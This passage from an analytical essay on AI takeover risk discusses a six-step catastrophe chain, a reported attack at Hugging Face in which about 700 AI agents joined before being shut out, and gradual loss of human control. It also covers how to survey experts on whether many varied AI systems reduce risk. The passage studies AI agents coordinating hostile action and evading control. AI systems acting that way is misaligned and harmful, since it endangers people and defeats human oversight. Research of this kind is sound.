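5. The result is a catastrophe for civilisation.
6. People can't preserve or rebuild what they need for a viable future.

Each step needs its own evidence. The Hugging Face attack is good evidence for the first two steps and some evidence for the third, since about 700 agents joined in. The attack failed at the fourth step, when Hugging Face shut the agents out, so it shows little about whether people could stop a larger attack or recover from one. This is one reason to be cautious about Cotra's impression that the Hugging Face attack was more than halfway to a takeover.

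People could lose control of AI even if no system is hostile. Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a slower route, in which people hand over more and more important decisions to AI until they have no realistic way to take them back. Having many varied AI systems might not prevent this, since people could become as dependent on a hundred systems as on one.

They warn that barriers can share weaknesses, since the institutions that should prevent a disaster may also be needed for recovery. Using independently built AI systems for prevention and recovery would help if it kept one fault from disabling both.

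Survival stories produce a number but can leave the mechanism vague, so it is hard to find out which judgement was wrong. A chain of events is easier to check and shows where a safeguard would help, but a government can't use it to work out whether the risk is 1% or 30%. It also covers only the routes somebody has thought of.

### Whether more AI systems would raise or lower the risk

None of these surveys asked whether a larger or more varied population of AI systems would make people safer. *Expert Survey* (2025) is slightly more relevant. Specialists scored research topics by importance and by how likely the work was to succeed, and they consistently ranked research on interactions between AI systems highly. But an expert could consider the topic important and still believe that extra systems reduce the risk.

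A useful survey question would have to specify:

- whether the added systems are copies or independently built
- whether total computing power stays the same or grows with the number of systems
- whether developers take as much care as before, or race because they have more competitors
- which outcome counts, such as one system turning hostile, most of them doing so, or a hostile system causing serious harm
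- when the outcome has to happen

A survey could ask experts to compare two worlds with the same number of AI agents, equally capable and equally carefully made. In one, every agent runs on the same model. In the other, ten independently built models each run a tenth of the agents. The experts would estimate the chance, in each world, that hostile AI systems kill at least a million people by 2035. A second question could let competition affect how careful the developers are. If a single question covered both, two experts who otherwise agreed might give opposite answers because only one of them was thinking about a race between developers.

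Experts could still all be wrong for the same reason, since many of them have read the same papers and argued with the same colleagues. If the errors of any two experts had a correlation of 0.2, the average of even a very large panel would be no more accurate than the average of five independent experts. Confidence intervals like those in the Delphi study don't account for this, because they measure how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the whole group might be from the truth.

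Expert judgement is most useful for suggesting untested mechanisms and deciding which to test first. It can't supply a rate that nobody has measured, and neither could Forethought's guess about the number of destroyers. Experts could instead predict results that researchers will be able to check within a year or so. For example, they could predict how often at least one agent would report the others to a person if researchers gave agents from five developers an impossible task and a shared message board. Comparing their predictions with the results would show which experts understand how groups of AI agents behave, though an expert who was right about a test could still be wrong about a catastrophe.
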